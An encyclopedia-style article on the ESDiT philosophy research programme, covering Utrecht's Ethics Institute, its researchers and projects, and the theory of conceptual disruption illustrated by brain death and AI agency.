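# The Utrecht Ethics Institute in the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) programme

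## What the programme is and how it is organised

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a ten-year Dutch research programme in philosophy. Its members study technologies such as artificial intelligence, robots, gene editing and climate engineering, and are especially interested in cases where a technology upsets the ideas people would normally use to judge it. Seven institutions run the programme. The philosopher Philip Brey leads it from the University of Twente, and the Ethics Institute of Utrecht University has been a partner from the start.

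### The grant and the partners

The programme's funding comes from Gravitation (*Zwaartekracht* in Dutch), a scheme through which the Dutch ministry of education, culture and science pays for long-running fundamental research by groups of leading scientists. The scheme is for work that a single researcher would struggle to launch, according to Erasmus Magazine's *160 million euros for research into brain disorders, blindness and energy storage*. The Dutch research council, NWO, runs the competition. Researchers from any discipline may apply, and an international committee compares all the proposals, so philosophers compete with geneticists and mathematicians for the same money.

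Under that arrangement, the committee picked six winners from 41 applications in the 2013 round, and none came from the arts, humanities or social sciences, according to CWI (2013), the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science. The ministry and NWO said they would look at whether the procedure needed changing to protect those fields.

ESDiT won €17.9 million in the 2019 Gravitation round. It was the first philosophy project to receive a Gravitation grant, according to University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, and one of six winners that shared €113.5 million. Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research* lists the subjects of the other five: the genetics of brain disorders, the microbes around plant roots, mental illness, the effect of surroundings and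 habits on health, and AI systems that work alongside people. ESDiT's award was the second smallest of the six, which ranged from €17.4 million to €20.3 million. The journalist Merel Postma, introducing an interview with one of the applicants, read the round as a turn towards the responsible use of technology. That description fits ESDiT and probably the AI project, but it is hard to see how it fits the research on plant microbes.

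The participating institutions commit their own money alongside the grant as matching funds. This brings the budget to €27 million, according to *Research Programme Manager*, a vacancy notice that Twente placed on AcademicTransfer in 2024. The institutions therefore contribute about €9 million, a third of the total.

The programme runs from January 2020 to December 2029, according to both the vacancy notice and the full project description, TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*. Some partner pages list different dates. TU Eindhoven's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)* lists 2019 to 2028, and University of Twente's *ESDIT* lists September 2021 to August 2025. The Twente dates cannot be right, because the grant lasts ten years.

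Brey was the main applicant. His five co-applicants were Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of Delft University of Technology, Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente, Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven University of Technology, and Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht, who applied on behalf of the Ethics Institute. Their four universities are the main partners. Wageningen University & Research, Leiden University and University Medical Center Utrecht also take part.

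Twente, Delft, Eindhoven and Wageningen are the four Dutch technical universities, and they already had a joint centre for the ethics of technology, 4TU.Ethics. Utrecht is the only main partner from outside that group. The applicants probably wanted it for its practical philosophy, which they planned to combine with the ethics of technology. Practical philosophy includes ethics and social and political philosophy, and it had been studying concepts such as justice and autonomy with little attention to technology.

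A Management Board of nine professors and the programme manager sets the strategy, while a smaller Daily Board handles day-to-day management. The Scientific Advisory Board has outside members such as Colleen Murphy, whose appointment the University of Illinois announced. According to AcademicTransfer, the Management Board also makes policy on matters including hiring, open-access publishing and co-authorship. Co-authorship matters more here than in most of philosophy, where people tend to write alone, because ESDiT's members often publish in groups from several universities, so a result rarely belongs to one institution.

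### Social disruption and conceptual disruption

In *Interview with Philip Brey* (Rueda Etxebarria and Ausín, 2021), Brey calls a technology socially disruptive if it changes life far beyond the domain it was designed for. It may alter daily routines, institutions, culture and work, and sometimes basic beliefs and values. His historical examples include the printing press, the steam engine and the internet.

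The contraceptive pill shows how far a technology's effects can spread. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the programme's textbook, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023) describe what happened after the pill arrived in the 1960s. Women could delay having children or decide against it, so they could plan on long years of study. The share of women among law and medical students rose sharply soon after unmarried women could get the pill. People also married later, including those who never took it. The chapter attributes these changes only partly to the pill, because other social changes were happening at the same time.

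ESDiT's members use "disruption" to mean a change that prevents some important part of social life from continuing as before and causes disorder or upheaval. Business writers use the word more narrowly, for a new product that makes older companies obsolete. ESDiT's members also warn against blaming a single device, because the disruptor is usually a larger system of people, rules and machines, as with the contact-tracing apps and mass vaccination programmes of the COVID-19 pandemic.

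This definition seems to exclude little. By 2021 Brey and his colleagues had counted about sixty current technologies as socially disruptive, among them blockchain, smart grids and genome editing. Such a broad label gives little help in deciding which technologies to study first. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) address this problem by proposing a new definition, meant to pick out technologies that need ethical study *because* they disrupt. Their examples include deepfakes and cultured meat. They argue that such technologies make it harder for people to work out what is right and to coordinate with each other, and that some groups have fewer resources for coping with this. In their view, disruption is therefore a burden and counts against a technology to some degree, even if it eventually leads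 to moral progress. The article appeared in September 2026, so the programme's members were still working on their most basic term more than six years after it began.

Conceptual disruption is a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise the concept. The standard example is death. After the mechanical ventilator was invented around the middle of the twentieth century, hospitals had patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains showed no activity. The usual signs of life and death conflicted, and doctors had to know whether these patients were alive, not least because this determined whether they could take organs for transplantation. A medical committee considered several solutions, including a new definition of death, and proposed the concept of brain death.

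The word "may" in the definition matters. After thinking it over, people can have good reasons to keep a concept as it is, or only to make it more precise. (Hopster, who works at Utrecht, and the philosopher Guido Löhr have sorted such challenges into types.)

What counts as a disruption also depends on what people were used to before. Van de Poel and colleagues give the example of social media in African countries where political debate happens on foreign-owned platforms that national institutions can do little to check. The damage to the idea of a public sphere looks larger from there than from Europe. For this reason, they argue in the chapter for drawing on non-Western traditions, and they concede that much of the book still takes a Western view.

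### Why the concepts come first

The applicants' case for the programme goes in four steps:

1. New technologies are merging with one another and will change everyday life, culture and institutions.
2. Some of them also unsettle basic concepts, such as autonomy, responsibility, democracy and the line between the natural and the artificial.
3. Ethicists use those same concepts when they judge technologies.
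4. They therefore cannot simply go on using them, and have to re-examine them first.

The applicants called for a "reflective turn" in the ethics of technology, by which they meant that the field should examine its own tools. The concept of nature is one example. A common objection to cooling the planet by dimming sunlight is that this would interfere with nature. Anyone who makes this objection first has to explain what they mean by "nature", because if people can set the brightness of the sun and the composition of the air, it is no longer clear what the word refers to or whether leaving nature alone is still an option.

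When the grant was announced, Brey said that researchers must update the concepts and values before they can use them to study technology. This seems too strong, because deciding whether a concept needs changing already takes moral judgement about what it is for and what is at stake. The committee on brain death, for example, considered the ethical consequences of each possible definition while choosing one. The project description says only that ethicists cannot use these concepts "unproblematically". This weaker claim avoids the objection and is enough to justify the research, though it doesn't set a strict order of work.

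Brey's second motive was dissatisfaction with his own field. He told Rueda Etxebarria and Ausín that too many people were doing case studies without building theory, and that a new wave of AI ethicists was ignoring decades of earlier work on technology. The field had also split into subfields such as nanoethics, robot ethics, neuroethics and climate ethics. The applicants wanted methods that would work across all of these, and wrote that nobody had produced such methods before.

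### The research lines

The applicants divided the work into four research lines, each with researchers from several universities. Three of the lines are organised by what the technologies affect, and AcademicTransfer gives the official names.

"The human condition" covers people's capacities, experience and understanding of themselves. Brain-computer interfaces fall under this heading, as does artificial womb technology, which might one day separate pregnancy from the body.

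The research line "Nature, life and human intervention" deals with the living world and the climate. Vincent Blok coordinates it, and the Wageningen team's work on it includes doctoral projects on synthetic biology and biomimicry, the imitation of nature in design (Wageningen University & Research's *NWO Gravitation program on Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDIT)*).

"The future of a free and fair society" covers politics, institutions and culture. One worry is that a technology can harm some groups more than others, for instance when a bank lets a biased AI system decide who gets a mortgage. Another is how social media and data analysis affect democracy.

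The fourth line is called "Synthesis: Ethics of Technology, Practical Philosophy, and Modern Technology-Driven Societies". Its members were to combine the methods from the other three lines and work out what those methods mean for philosophy as a whole and for its cooperation with other fields.

These lines overlap, as van de Poel and colleagues acknowledge. An artificial womb, for example, would change both society and the human body. The lines also cut across the technologies, which TU Delft groups into three clusters: digital technologies, technologies of biology and the brain, and technologies for energy and the environment.

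The structure has since changed. A Twente vacancy from spring 2026, posted on University Positions, mentions nine research lines and three "synthesising workshops", but names only one of the lines, "New Methods for Ethics". The 2024 vacancy still listed the four original lines, so the change probably came between the two vacancies. The programme has also grown to more than 130 researchers.

### What the applicants promised

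The project description ends with four outcomes:

- comprehensive new approaches for analysing socially disruptive technologies, evaluating them morally and developing them responsibly;
- new analyses of core philosophical and moral concepts, and new versions of them, that will transform the ethics of technology and "possibly the field of philosophy as a whole";
- new ways for philosophers and engineers to work together;
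- studies of the new technologies themselves that apply these approaches and lead to ethical frameworks for them.

Some of these are much easier to check than others. People can see whether a method or a case study exists and try it out, but whether a set of papers has transformed a field is a matter of opinion that probably nobody can settle by 2029.

### The programme in 2026

Brey still appears to lead the programme. An undated University of Twente profile, *Prof.Dr. Philip Brey*, lists him as the current leader, and he was the contact for the 2026 vacancy. Roeser was vice leader in 2024.

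There is little outside assessment of ESDiT's results. NWO commissioned a review of the whole Gravitation scheme, and Dialogic's *Evaluation of the Gravity Programme* (2024) was favourable. It found that the scheme was prestigious, that nothing else did the same job, and that the science was good. It also found that NWO could tell the groups it funds more clearly what it expects, and could set them targets. But the review covers 38 consortia and €850 million, and its published summary does not single out ESDiT, so it is not evidence either way on the four promises.

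The 2026 vacancy gives more detail about the first of them. Twente sought a postdoctoral researcher to develop methods for ethically assessing disruptive technologies, because it considered existing approaches "poorly equipped" for the task. These tend to focus on single actions, isolated design choices or fixed lists of values, and so miss changes in how a whole society is organised. The new methods are to be practical and validated, with case studies from several areas of technology. The post lasts three years, with a preferred start date of September 2026. It would then end four months before the programme does, leaving little time for others in ESDiT to use the results.

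The consortium also runs schools for doctoral students. The second, held in February 2026, was a week on conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision or replacement of concepts (4TU.Ethics' *LC6 Conceptual Engineering, Social Disruption, and Technology*).

ESDiT and 4TU.Ethics also planned a joint international conference in Wageningen for 4 to 6 November 2026. 4TU.Ethics' *4TU-ESDiT conference blog series 2026* describes its theme as what the philosophy and ethics of technology mean in turbulent times, and covers AI, synthetic biology and quantum technologies alongside climate change, authoritarianism and geopolitical tension. The grant proposal had also mentioned climate change, but as a problem that disruptive technologies might help to solve, and it did not discuss authoritarianism or tension between states. The speakers listed in PhilEvents' *Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*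 came from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, the University of Reading and the University of Pretoria.

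## Utrecht's researchers and their projects

PhD candidates and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts do much of ESDiT's work at Utrecht's Ethics Institute. The institute advertises a post with a research question attached, and permanent staff supervise the person hired, often with someone from another university in the consortium. The PhD project on humanoid robots is a good example because it is documented from the vacancy to the finished thesis.

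### The humanoid robot project

Utrecht University advertised the post on AcademicTransfer (2020), with a deadline of 29 August 2020. The project started from two trends. Engineers were building robots that look and act like people, including care robots for children with autism and the show robot Sophia, to which Saudi Arabia had awarded honorary citizenship. AI systems were starting to take part in decisions once left to humans, such as whether doctors should resuscitate a coma patient. If the two trends merged, looking and acting human would no longer be unique to humans. The candidate would study what this means for the special moral importance people attach to being human, including who counts as a moral agent (a being that can act rightly or wrongly) and who counts as a moral patient (a being that others can wrong).

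The post belonged to the research line "The human condition". The first contract lasted 18 months, and the university would extend it to four years if the candidate did well. The planned supervisors were Ingrid Robeyns and Sven Nyholm of Utrecht and Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente.

Cindy Friedman took the post. Her profile at the technical universities' joint ethics centre, 4TU's *Cindy Friedman*, adds a fourth supervisor, Lily Frank, who worked at Eindhoven. *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (Friedman, 2025), the thesis she completed in March 2025, lists her supervisors as Robeyns, Nyholm, Frank and Lucie White, an assistant professor at Utrecht, but no longer includes Verbeek. Nyholm had stayed on as a supervisor after moving to Munich.

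One of the three planned supervisors left the project and another moved abroad, but Friedman still finished about four and a half years after the application deadline. Sharing the supervision probably helped, since a candidate with only one supervisor has none when that professor leaves. The team always included a member from a technical university, first from Twente and later from Eindhoven.

The vacancy covered both robots and AI and centred on the moral status of humanity, but Friedman's thesis is a collection of papers on humanoid robots and how relating to them as if they were human affects people and their interactions with the robots. PhD candidates in the programme evidently have some room to reshape the project they applied for.

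Utrecht awarded the degree, but the 4TU centre published the thesis as volume 39 of its Simon Stevin series (4TU.Ethics' *Publications in the Simon Stevin series*). Utrecht isn't one of the four technical universities behind that centre, so the thesis is partly a joint product, although it has only one author.

### The senior staff

Robeyns helped apply for the grant and has served on the Management Board. She works mostly in political philosophy and ethics. Utrecht University's *Supervised Work* lists six theses she supervised between 2015 and 2025, on subjects such as distributive justice, development policy and disability. Only Friedman's has a technology in its title. Her focus fits the applicants' plan for Utrecht to supply the practical philosophy.

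Joel Anderson, who has also been on the board, supervises several of the institute's ESDiT researchers. He, Jeroen Hopster and Björn Lundgren proposed a new definition of socially disruptive technologies in a 2026 article.

As an associate professor at the Ethics Institute, Nyholm worked on moral responsibility and on how people interact with robots, including whether people should want to control humanoid robots. By 2023 he was professor of the ethics of artificial intelligence at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, so some of the programme's best-known work on robots began at Utrecht but was published under his Munich affiliation.

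Hopster received his PhD from Utrecht in 2019, in a research programme on evolutionary ethics. He then studied climate uncertainty and precaution at the University of Graz, and later became an assistant professor at Utrecht (4TU.Ethics' *Jeroen Hopster*). He mainly studies how technologies disrupt societies, concepts and morals, and his work on concepts is probably Utrecht's largest theoretical contribution to ESDiT. He tried to define socially disruptive technologies in a 2021 article, five years before the joint one.

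Some of this work also has funding from outside ESDiT. Hopster acknowledges both ESDiT's Gravitation grant and a personal Veni grant from NWO in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a joint paper on the role of concepts when technology changes morality.

### Lundgren, Buhr and Gwagwa

In 2023 Lundgren was a postdoctoral researcher at Utrecht, where he worked on the methods of the ethics of technology. The new definition is the clearest result of that work. The article also appears in the research database of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Anderson and Hopster are both at Utrecht, so the listing probably means that Lundgren has since moved.

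Lorina Buhr studies finitude and irreversibility in nature, according to her Utrecht University staff profile, *Dr. Lorina Buhr*. Her background is in the history of philosophy, and her 2021 doctoral thesis was on political power and Aristotle's concept of *dynamis* (roughly, capacity or potential). Her examples are the extinction of species and "de-extinction", the attempt to bring lost species back. People normally take extinction to be final. If biologists could produce an animal very similar to a mammoth, someone would have to decide whether it was a mammoth or a new animal that resembles one. The answer matters for conservation because extinction may look less serious to people who think it can be undone.

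Arthur Gwagwa's PhD project was about power relations between countries. In an essay for the journal *Global Policy*, he pointed out that China holds much of Africa's data infrastructure, while the United States can exert great power from a distance over public life in other countries (Utrecht University's *A manifesto for African digital sovereignty*). In response, Gwagwa and Townsend proposed a relational idea of self-determination, suited to countries that depend on each other's technology, in *Re-imagining Africa's sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*.

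He developed this further in his dissertation, which he completed in December 2024 under Anderson, Hopster and Dorothea Gädeke. In *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World*, Gwagwa (2024) argues that the United States, China, Russia and the European Union are competing for digital dominance, and that foreign algorithms and data systems give outsiders arbitrary power over Africans' choices. He proposes African unity as a response, but ties it to non-domination because some African leaders have used appeals to unity to stay in power and suppress human rights, sometimes while aligning themselves with China or Russia. In political philosophy, a person is dominated if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. Unity in this sense would have to protect Africans from their own governments as well as from foreign companies and states.

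This is one of the programme's more concrete attempts to revise a concept, and its use of Pan-African thought partly answers the worry about ESDiT's Western outlook. It is less clear how much of the revision is due to technology. Leaders could abuse the idea of unity long before AI, and the case against that abuse would hold without AI. But AI adds a new form of outside power, which makes a workable idea of unity more urgently needed.

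### Howdle and mutual justification

Giles Howdle's project concerns moral theory itself. His three-year post was in the synthesis line, under Anderson and Hopster. Utrecht University's vacancy for the post, *Mutual Justification and Disruptive Technology*, starts from the observation that new technologies often leave people morally disoriented. Familiar principles may not fit the new situation, the consequences are hard to foresee, and people no longer share the intuitions they used to rely on.

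That is a problem for theories based on mutual justification. On these theories, an action is permissible, or a principle has authority, if people could justify it to those it would affect. Three families of theory use the idea in different ways:

- **Contractualism.** In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the objections that different people would have to it with the objections they would have to the alternatives.
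- **Constructivism.** Moral principles are valid because they result from a correct procedure of practical reasoning, and do not exist independently of it. In the Kantian version, the procedure asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. Someone who breaks promises while relying on others to keep theirs fails this test.
- **Discourse ethics.** For Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a free and equal discussion. He held that people need to have such discussions in reality, and that a philosopher cannot simply imagine the outcome.

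All three need some account of who is owed a justification, and some common ground from which to argue. Technology can unsettle either one.

To work out what justifications a person and an AI owe each other, a contractualist has to know whether the AI can have an objection of its own, and a discourse ethicist has to know whether it is a participant whose agreement counts. The theory's own test seems unable to settle this, because applying it requires first deciding whether the AI is included in "everyone affected". Philosophers know this difficulty from debates about animals and future generations, but AI systems are harder to exclude because they can take part in the conversation.

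Another of the vacancy's examples involves a change in the common ground among the same people. People now share the costs of illness partly because nobody knows who will need help. If doctors could predict everyone's future health precisely, the healthy would know in advance that they would pay in more than they got back, and they could object to sharing on that basis. A contractualist would then have to say whether the objection is reasonable. Appealing to solidarity would not be enough, because people would be arguing about its meaning and force. The vacancy's remaining example is virtual reality, where it may be unclear what the approval of everyone affected would involve.

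Ethicists of technology have more practical ways of dealing with such situations. They consult the people involved, study the context, and try to build values into the design. These procedures keep working when concepts change, whereas the moral theorists' standard may not, but they don't guarantee that the result is right. They can produce an agreement that is still unjustified. Residents might accept a surveillance system, for example, because nobody explained it properly or because they had no better offer. The project was designed to find out what moral theorists and ethicists of technology can learn from each other.

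According to his own summary in Utrecht University's *Giles Howdle*, Howdle defended a constructivist account of the foundations of morality in his PhD at Edinburgh and has since worked on the nature of artificial agency. He asks when and how people can justify a disruption to those it affects, and what happens to ethical theories if technology changes moral concepts that those theories treat as largely fixed. A constructivist could reply that morality rests on something all agents share, so it survives a change in people's intuitions. That reply would make it more important to know whether an AI system is an agent.

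### Newer projects

Emma Kopeinigg started a PhD on ageing in autumn 2024. Like Friedman, she has a contract of 18 plus 30 months and supervisors from two universities. Chris Wareham and Marcel Verweij of Utrecht supervise her with Naomi Jacobs of Twente. The project assumes that "age" combines several things that technology may separate. Utrecht University's *PhD in Ethics* (2024), the vacancy for the post, gives life extension and AI avatars as examples of technologies that could make a person's biological or calendar age matter less and social ideas of age matter more. Since people attach expectations to each phase of life, this might also change what they mean by personhood, a meaningful life and vulnerability.

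The institute has also advertised a PhD on solidarity, supervised by Verweij, Juri Viehoff and another member of the consortium (Utrecht University's *Reconceptualising Solidarity for Technologically Disrupted Contexts*). Solidarity often grows out of shared roles, for example among workers or citizens, and the project is about what happens to it when genomics in health care or AI in the gig economy changes those roles. In *Solidariteit en de gedigitaliseerde werkplek* ("Solidarity and the digitalised workplace"), Viehoff (2025) distinguishes the solidarity of making something together from the solidarity of resisting an employer together, and argues that replacing human colleagues with AI agents weakens both.

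Utrecht advertised two more positions in 2025. One was a PhD on how to govern disruptive technologies legitimately when power is spread across governments, companies, international bodies and technical communities (Utrecht University's *PhD in Ethics and/or Political Philosophy*). The other was a three-year postdoc on epistemic agency, the capacity of individuals and groups to form and assert claims to knowledge (Utrecht University's *Postdoc in Ethics, Technology, and Epistemic Agency*). The contacts for the postdoc were Anderson and Carina Prunkl, an assistant professor in the ethics of technology at Utrecht. The researcher would study how technologies weaken or strengthen this capacity and what disruption requires of it, since people most need reliable knowledge when their circumstances are changing.

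Both 2025 vacancies, which closed in June, mention nine research lines, so the programme had been reorganised by then. The new lines include "Democracy, Justice, and Solidarity" and "Autonomy, Agency, and Human Nature".

### The textbook, the podcast and the workshop

The 2023 textbook is the programme's most visible joint product and is free to read. Hopster was the only one of its eight editors then at Utrecht. Five of its 32 authors worked there, according to the biographies in van de Poel and colleagues. Hopster led the chapter on conceptual disruption, to which Lundgren contributed, and drafted part of the introduction. Buhr worked on the chapter about climate engineering, and Gwagwa on the one about social media and democracy. Friedman and Gwagwa contributed to the chapter on social robots, which Nyholm led from Munich. The chapter on artificial wombs has no Utrecht author. Robeyns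 helped conceive the book and commented on a nearly final version, and Anderson commented on earlier drafts.

To keep so many authors consistent, the group agreed on definitions of its main terms. Each chapter on a particular technology also covers what that technology disrupts, which concepts it challenges, and what new issues it raises.

University Medical Center Utrecht is one of ESDiT's seven partners, but none of the authors gives it as an affiliation. The Management Board's foreword names five universities as the programme's leaders, and the medical centre is not among them. It appears to play a small part in the programme, at least in the published philosophy.

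ESDiT also makes a podcast in which members interview each other about their research. In November 2021 Nyholm interviewed Friedman, his PhD student, about a paper on moral relations between humans and robots (ESDiT's *Cindy Friedman on "Social Robots"* (2021)). Nyholm was a guest in another episode, and White discussed whether the COVID-19 lockdowns were justified. Apple Podcasts lists 19 episodes, most 30 to 50 minutes long.

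ESDiT's Impact Committee, which Jacobs chairs, planned a workshop where philosophers and ethicists of technology would meet professionals from government and the media whose work AI was disrupting. The invited speakers were Giulia Bössenecker, an AI adviser to the Dutch government, and Thomas Boeschoten, who leads data and innovation at the media company DPG Media. Each would describe problems AI was causing in their work, and ESDiT researchers, including Prunkl, would respond. Everyone would then split into small groups to look for solutions. The organisers hoped the workshop would eventually lead to guidelines or practical tools. An advantage of this format is that the practitioners choose the problems, whereas in most of the institute's projects the philosophers set the question before anyone else is involved.

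## How technology disrupts concepts, and what to do about it

Much of the theory of conceptual disruption comes from Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It builds on Hopster's earlier work on social disruption, done at the University of Twente before he joined the staff at Utrecht.

### Social disruption

In *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, Hopster (2021) lists seven things that make a technology more disruptive:

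- it affects basic beliefs, values or human capacities;
- it affects many areas of life;
- people have strong feelings about its effects;
- its effects are morally important;
- it causes a lot of uncertainty;
- the change comes quickly;
- the change is hard to reverse.

A technology doesn't have to meet all seven, but Hopster treats the first as central. Floppy disks transformed the market for data storage but didn't affect people's basic concepts, whereas AI challenges ideas about agency, responsibility and intelligence. He calls this kind of challenge a "deep disruption".

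A technology can also be very important without being disruptive. Modern societies depend on wastewater treatment, but it keeps existing practices going, so Hopster calls it a socially *sustaining* technology. Green energy is harder to classify because it lets people go on using a lot of power but upsets the long reliance on fossil fuels. Hopster counts it as disruptive because it changes at least one important status quo. This criterion leaves a lot of room for judgement, since most major technologies change something important.

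In 2021 Hopster also thought that disruption could be good or bad, depending on the case. Under the 2026 definition he proposed with Anderson and Lundgren, disruption counts against a technology, so he seems to have changed his mind.

In *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, Hopster (2022) distinguishes four levels at which ethicists can assess a technology. Three come from a method Philip Brey helped develop for anticipating ethical problems, and Hopster added the fourth, the level of society.

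| Level | What ethicists assess | Example | Approach that suits it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The basic technique | CRISPR gene editing, which can cause unintended DNA changes near the target | Foresight |
| Artifact | A product or procedure | Bioplastics; removing carbon dioxide from the air | Foresight, or building values into the design |
| Application | A use in a particular setting | Battlefield drones; care robots | Design, or studying how a technology shapes its users' morals |
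| Society | The wider social change | Deepfakes and trust online | Treating the technology's introduction as a social experiment, and regulating it along the way |

The approaches differ because of the Collingridge dilemma. Engineers can still change a technology early on, when nobody knows what it will do to society, but by the time its effects are clear, it is hard to change.

Conceptual disruption often appears only after a technology is in use. The mechanical ventilator worked as intended, and it disrupted the concept of death only when hospitals used it on patients with severe brain injuries. By then, changing the concepts was easier than giving up the machine.

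### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, describe a sequence of three steps:

1. A technology changes social life, for example by bringing new objects, practices or norms.
2. The change causes a problem with people's concepts.
3. People respond by introducing, revising or dropping a concept, or by deliberately keeping one that is under pressure.

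Conceptual disruption can take several forms. In a *conceptual gap*, no existing concept fits the new thing. In a *conceptual overlap*, two or more competing concepts seem to fit. In a *conceptual misalignment*, a concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with values its users hold on reflection. Misalignments are the easiest to miss, because people can go on using the concept without difficulty. Hopster and Löhr took the first two terms from legal scholarship and added the third. They don't claim that the list is complete.

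### Brain death in three stages

Their main example is brain death, which they follow through three stages:

1. **Before mechanical ventilation.** Doctors could tell the living from the dead with the concepts they had, and nobody needed the concept of brain death.
2. **The uncertainty.** By the 1960s, ventilators had left doctors and families unsure whether some patients with severe brain injuries were alive. They also didn't know whether switching off the machine would be killing or letting die. Hopster and Löhr class this as a gap.
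3. **The new concept.** "Brain death" came with ethical codes that told doctors and families what they could do. In other cases people could go on using "alive" and "dead" as before.

Most philosophers who write about conceptual engineering think its purpose is amelioration, or making concepts better. Sally Haslanger, for example, proposed new definitions of "woman" and "man" to help the fight for gender equality. She thought the existing concepts were flawed, regardless of any new technology.

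Brain death doesn't fit this pattern. The new concept was an improvement on the confusion of the second stage, but not obviously on the first, when medicine had no use for it. It gave people back an ability they had lost. Hopster and Löhr call this *adaptation*. (Hopster came up with the notion, and Löhr contrasted it with amelioration.)

One could object that restoring a lost ability is also an improvement, so adaptation is just a kind of amelioration. Hopster and Löhr partly concede this, but reply that the improvement is to the whole network of concepts, given the new circumstances, and that nobody made the concept of death itself better. This seems right, but it makes the distinction depend on which stage one compares with. A clearer difference is that ameliorators start from a complaint about a concept, while people who adapt concepts react to a change in the world or prepare for one.

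The bigger problem with adaptation is that the old function may not be worth keeping. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023), the textbook's chapter on the theory, gives the example of "chastity" and "purity" in the 1960s. As contraceptives spread and society became more secular, most people replaced these concepts with others, such as trust and respect. Anyone trying to preserve the function of "chastity" would have missed the more important question of whether it should have that function at all.

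### What concepts are for

Hopster and Löhr think of concepts as tools that help people think and talk about the world, for instance by sorting patients into the living and the dead. Concepts also carry norms. Calling someone a friend implies something about how to treat them, and shared norms of this kind help people act together. Arguments about a concept are therefore often arguments about what people should do. Two people can agree on what data a company collects and still disagree about whether collecting it violates privacy.

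Concepts also depend on each other. If people widen the concept of an agent, they may have to rethink responsibility too. Hopster and Löhr describe adaptation as bringing these connected concepts back into equilibrium. They add that technology affects what people want from their concepts, a point Hopster returned to in his 2025 paper on conceptual mediation.

They deliberately define "function" loosely, as roughly whatever matters about a concept to the people using it in a given context. This avoids a long philosophical dispute, but people who want different things from a concept will disagree about whether it still serves its function.

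### Is an AI system an agent or an object?

The same steps apply to AI. "Agent" seems to fit systems that hold conversations and carry out tasks because of what they do, and "object" because they are manufactured products. This overlap matters because different social and legal norms apply to agents and objects. People could respond by extending "agent" to AI, by refusing to, or by introducing a new concept. Extending "agent" wouldn't necessarily improve the concept, but it would settle a question that AI had raised, so Hopster and Löhr count it as adaptation.

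Hopster and Löhr return to agency as an example of misalignment. In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter urging AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter described the companies as racing to build "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. A group of AI ethicists replied, in a statement from the DAIR Institute, that such language attributes agency to machines when accountability belongs to the people who build them. Hopster and Löhr read this reply as a charge of misalignment, because calling the systems agents helps developers avoid responsibility. The remedy would be to reserve the concept of agency for humans.

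This case is less convincing than brain death. Hopster and Löhr say that agency may not be enough for responsibility, which arguably also requires a human-like capacity to respond to reasons. They thought the AI systems of the time lacked this capacity. So people could call a system an agent and still hold its developer responsible, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does. If a later system did respond to reasons, the wish to hold developers accountable wouldn't be evidence that it was not an agent.

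It is also odd that the same question appears once as an overlap and once as a misalignment. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge in the textbook that people can disagree about which label fits a case.

### Quiet changes, other cultures and rival conceptions

The textbook chapter also covers conceptual changes that happen without disruption. Hopster and colleagues call a change "loud" if a disruption prompts it, as when engineers build something that fits no existing category. A "silent" change happens when people apply an old concept in a new area, as with "digital well-being" or "genetic privacy". The concept's meaning may shift without an obvious gap, overlap or misalignment. Silent changes might deserve more attention than they get, since nothing forces anyone to ask whether they are a good idea.

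Whether a technology disrupts a concept also depends on the culture. Robots blur the line between animate and inanimate things, but this would hardly trouble a community that already ascribes agency to artifacts. Giving a river legal rights challenges the traditional Western idea of a legal person much more than it challenges Māori thought. Contact between cultures can also disrupt concepts. In the African philosophy of Ubuntu, the moral community includes ancestors and future generations, whereas Western philosophers still debate whether the unborn have rights. Hopster and colleagues leave open how to decide where one community's set of concepts ends and another's begins.

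They also distinguish a concept from a *conception*, a particular interpretation of that concept. John Rawls's "justice as fairness" is one conception of justice, and people who reject it can still share the concept. Social media have made it hard to say where the democratic public sphere is, but people may still need the concept and disagree only about how to understand it.

This raises a doubt about the whole theory, which Löhr put in the title of a 2023 paper, *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* If only conceptions change, the term "conceptual disruption" exaggerates the change. Hopster and colleagues reply that a challenge to a conception can also count as a disruption, as long as one doesn't confuse it with the disruption of a concept. Van de Poel gives another reply in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (2025),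 where he uses "concept" as psychologists do, for the mental categories people sort things with. Concepts in that sense are close to what Löhr calls conceptions, so much of the disagreement is about what "concept" means.

### Uncertainty and conflict

In a 2022 paper, Löhr defined conceptual disruption partly by the uncertainty it causes about how to classify things. In *What is conceptual disruption?* (2024), Samuela Marchiori (Delft) and Kevin Scharp (Illinois and Twente) argue that such uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for conceptual disruption.

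They use exoplanets to argue that concepts can be disrupted without uncertainty about how they apply. Astronomers had defined planets as orbiting the sun. When they hypothesised similar objects around other stars, everyone agreed that these were not planets, moons or anything else familiar. Astronomers needed a new concept, but nobody was unsure how the old ones applied.

They use an example from physics to show that uncertainty is not sufficient. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured some neutrinos travelling faster than light. This caused considerable uncertainty, even though no concept had stopped working, until the physicists found a badly attached fibre-optic cable.

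The first example seems sound to me, but the second doesn't. Löhr was writing about uncertainty over the conditions for applying a concept. The physicists knew what "faster than light" meant, and were only unsure whether the neutrinos had travelled that fast. Marchiori and Scharp allow that their criticism might not apply to Löhr, since he offered his definition only for that paper.

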